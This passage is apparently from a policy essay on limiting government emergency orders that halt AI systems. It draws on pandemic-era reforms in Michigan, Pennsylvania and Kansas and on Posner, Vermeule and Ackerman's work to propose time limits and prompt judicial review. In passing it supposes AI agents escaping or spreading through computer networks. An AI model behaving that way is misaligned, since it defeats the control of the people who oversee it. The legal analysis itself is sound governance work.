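After long emergencies during the pandemic, several American states limited their governors' emergency powers. In Michigan, the legislature refused to extend the emergency beyond 30 April 2020. Governor Gretchen Whitmer ended it that day and immediately declared another. She also relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit. In October, the state's Supreme Court held that she could not restart the emergency in this way, and it struck down the 1945 law by four votes to three.

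Pennsylvania's reform would have prevented that manoeuvre. In addition to the 21-day limit, voters in 2021 barred the governor from declaring a new emergency on substantially the same facts without the legislature's consent. They also let the legislature end an emergency without the governor's signature. An AI law would need a similar rule to stop officials from reissuing an order as soon as it expires.

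The limit soon ended another emergency in Pennsylvania. The state had been under an emergency declaration over opioid deaths since January 2018 because the governor kept renewing it. In August 2021 the legislature declined to extend it, and it lapsed while people were still dying of overdoses. Critics of endless emergencies could reasonably say that a problem lasting more than three years needed ordinary laws. But the case also shows that a time limit ends emergency powers whether or not the danger has passed.

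A 2021 Kansas law let people challenge certain pandemic orders in court, required a hearing within 72 hours, and gave the judge seven days to rule. The government had to show that an order was narrowly tailored and used the least restrictive means, a standard much like the one California proposes for AI. A trial judge held the law unconstitutional that summer. The Kansas Supreme Court later set aside that part of his ruling without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

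A hearing within 72 hours would help an AI company much more than the 60 days that the Kill Switch Act allows for going to court. It would also be hard for the government, which might still be investigating what the system was doing. The judge could extend a halt for a few days on partial evidence and expect better evidence at the next hearing.

Most pandemic orders applied to everyone in a state, so it made sense for elected legislators to decide whether they should continue. An order against a single AI model depends on particular facts, such as whether the model's agents have escaped or its safeguards work. The pandemic reforms are therefore a closer guide to an order halting all frontier training than to one like the June order.

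### Trusting the executive or limiting its time

Legal scholars debated these choices long before anyone proposed an AI kill switch. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about counter-terrorism, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that courts should defer to the executive during an emergency because it can act quickly, keep secrets, and usually knows more than judges do. Judges do some good when they block a mistaken order, but they may cause a disaster if they block a necessary one. They also doubt the common claim that governments never give up powers they gain in an emergency. Posner and Vermeule later argued that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more effectively than legal rules do.

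In his article *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposes giving the president strong powers after a major terrorist attack, but only for about a week if the legislature is in session. A majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would require a 60% vote, the following two 70%, and every later extension 80%. He drew on South Africa's constitution, which also requires a larger majority after the first extension.

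As opposition grew, it would become easier to end the emergency. Once the threshold reached 80%, 21 of the 100 US senators could end it by voting against an extension. Ackerman also wanted opposition legislators to control the committees overseeing the emergency, and innocent detainees to be compensated. Applying the compensation idea to an AI halt would mean paying the customers and perhaps the developer if the danger turned out not to exist. That would reduce the incentive to resist an order, but it might make officials more hesitant to give one.

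Posner and Vermeule's argument from speed applies well to AI. An agent can spread through computer networks before lawyers finish their briefs, so requiring a judge's permission first could make the order useless. Their argument from knowledge applies less well, because officials depend on the developer for much of what they know about its model, and a judge could hear from the same engineers. In June, a prompt hearing would have let Anthropic show that weaker models could find the same flaws and would have required the government to respond.

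The government can also keep secrets while submitting to judicial review. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General can start emergency surveillance without a court's approval but must apply within seven days to a special court, whose judges examine classified evidence in private. That court has a reputation for approving almost everything, partly because it usually hears only from the government. A review of an AI halt could do better by letting the developer's security-cleared lawyers take part.

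Public opinion might restrain a president more in this area than in counter-terrorism, because millions of people would notice the loss of a popular chatbot, while few voters notice the detention of a foreigner. But public opinion would be weakest as a check on a quiet request to delay an unreleased model, which would attract little attention and also give courts the least to review.

The June order gives some support to Posner and Vermeule's doubts about legal limits. The White House wanted both models offline and found an export law that let it do that. If presidents will usually find some legal basis, refusing to pass a shutdown law won't prevent shutdowns, and may just mean they happen without a published test, a deadline or a hearing. That is a good reason even for people who distrust the president to support such a law. Lin's rulings against the Pentagon show that courts can still impose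 limits, but her first one came weeks after the government had acted.

Ackerman's schedule has the opposite weakness, because it could end a halt while the danger remains. It suits a danger that fades, as the fear of a second attack does if none comes. A model that can help design a biological weapon doesn't become safer after six months in storage. If 21 senators could end the halt, the developer would know how many it had to persuade. Congress also often fails to vote at all, so a dispute about something else could bring a dangerous system back.

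He would answer that a permanent danger calls for an ordinary law, which doesn't need to be renewed. He is right in principle, but Congress can take years to pass one. His schedule would work better for a halt to all frontier training, a major political decision that would affect the whole economy. It would be odd to make legislators vote every two months on whether one company's safeguards worked. The company might also argue that such a vote was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids.

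The two approaches could be combined. An official could halt one company's system at once, but the order would expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. Each extension would last 14 days and require evidence about the system's current condition, not just the concern that prompted the halt. Congress would vote only if the halt covered the whole industry. In June, the letter reached Anthropic on a Friday evening, so the government would have needed a judge to extend the order by Monday evening. The 19-day shutdown would have required at least two extensions, the first while Anthropic's engineers were in Washington discussing the repair.

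Such a timetable would still sometimes end a halt too early, because a judge might not understand the evidence or officials might miss the deadline. Allowing officials a single short automatic extension would reduce the risk from missed deadlines. A judge who needed help with the evidence could appoint a neutral expert, but the court would need to choose candidates before the emergency, and many people with the right knowledge work for the developer or its competitors.
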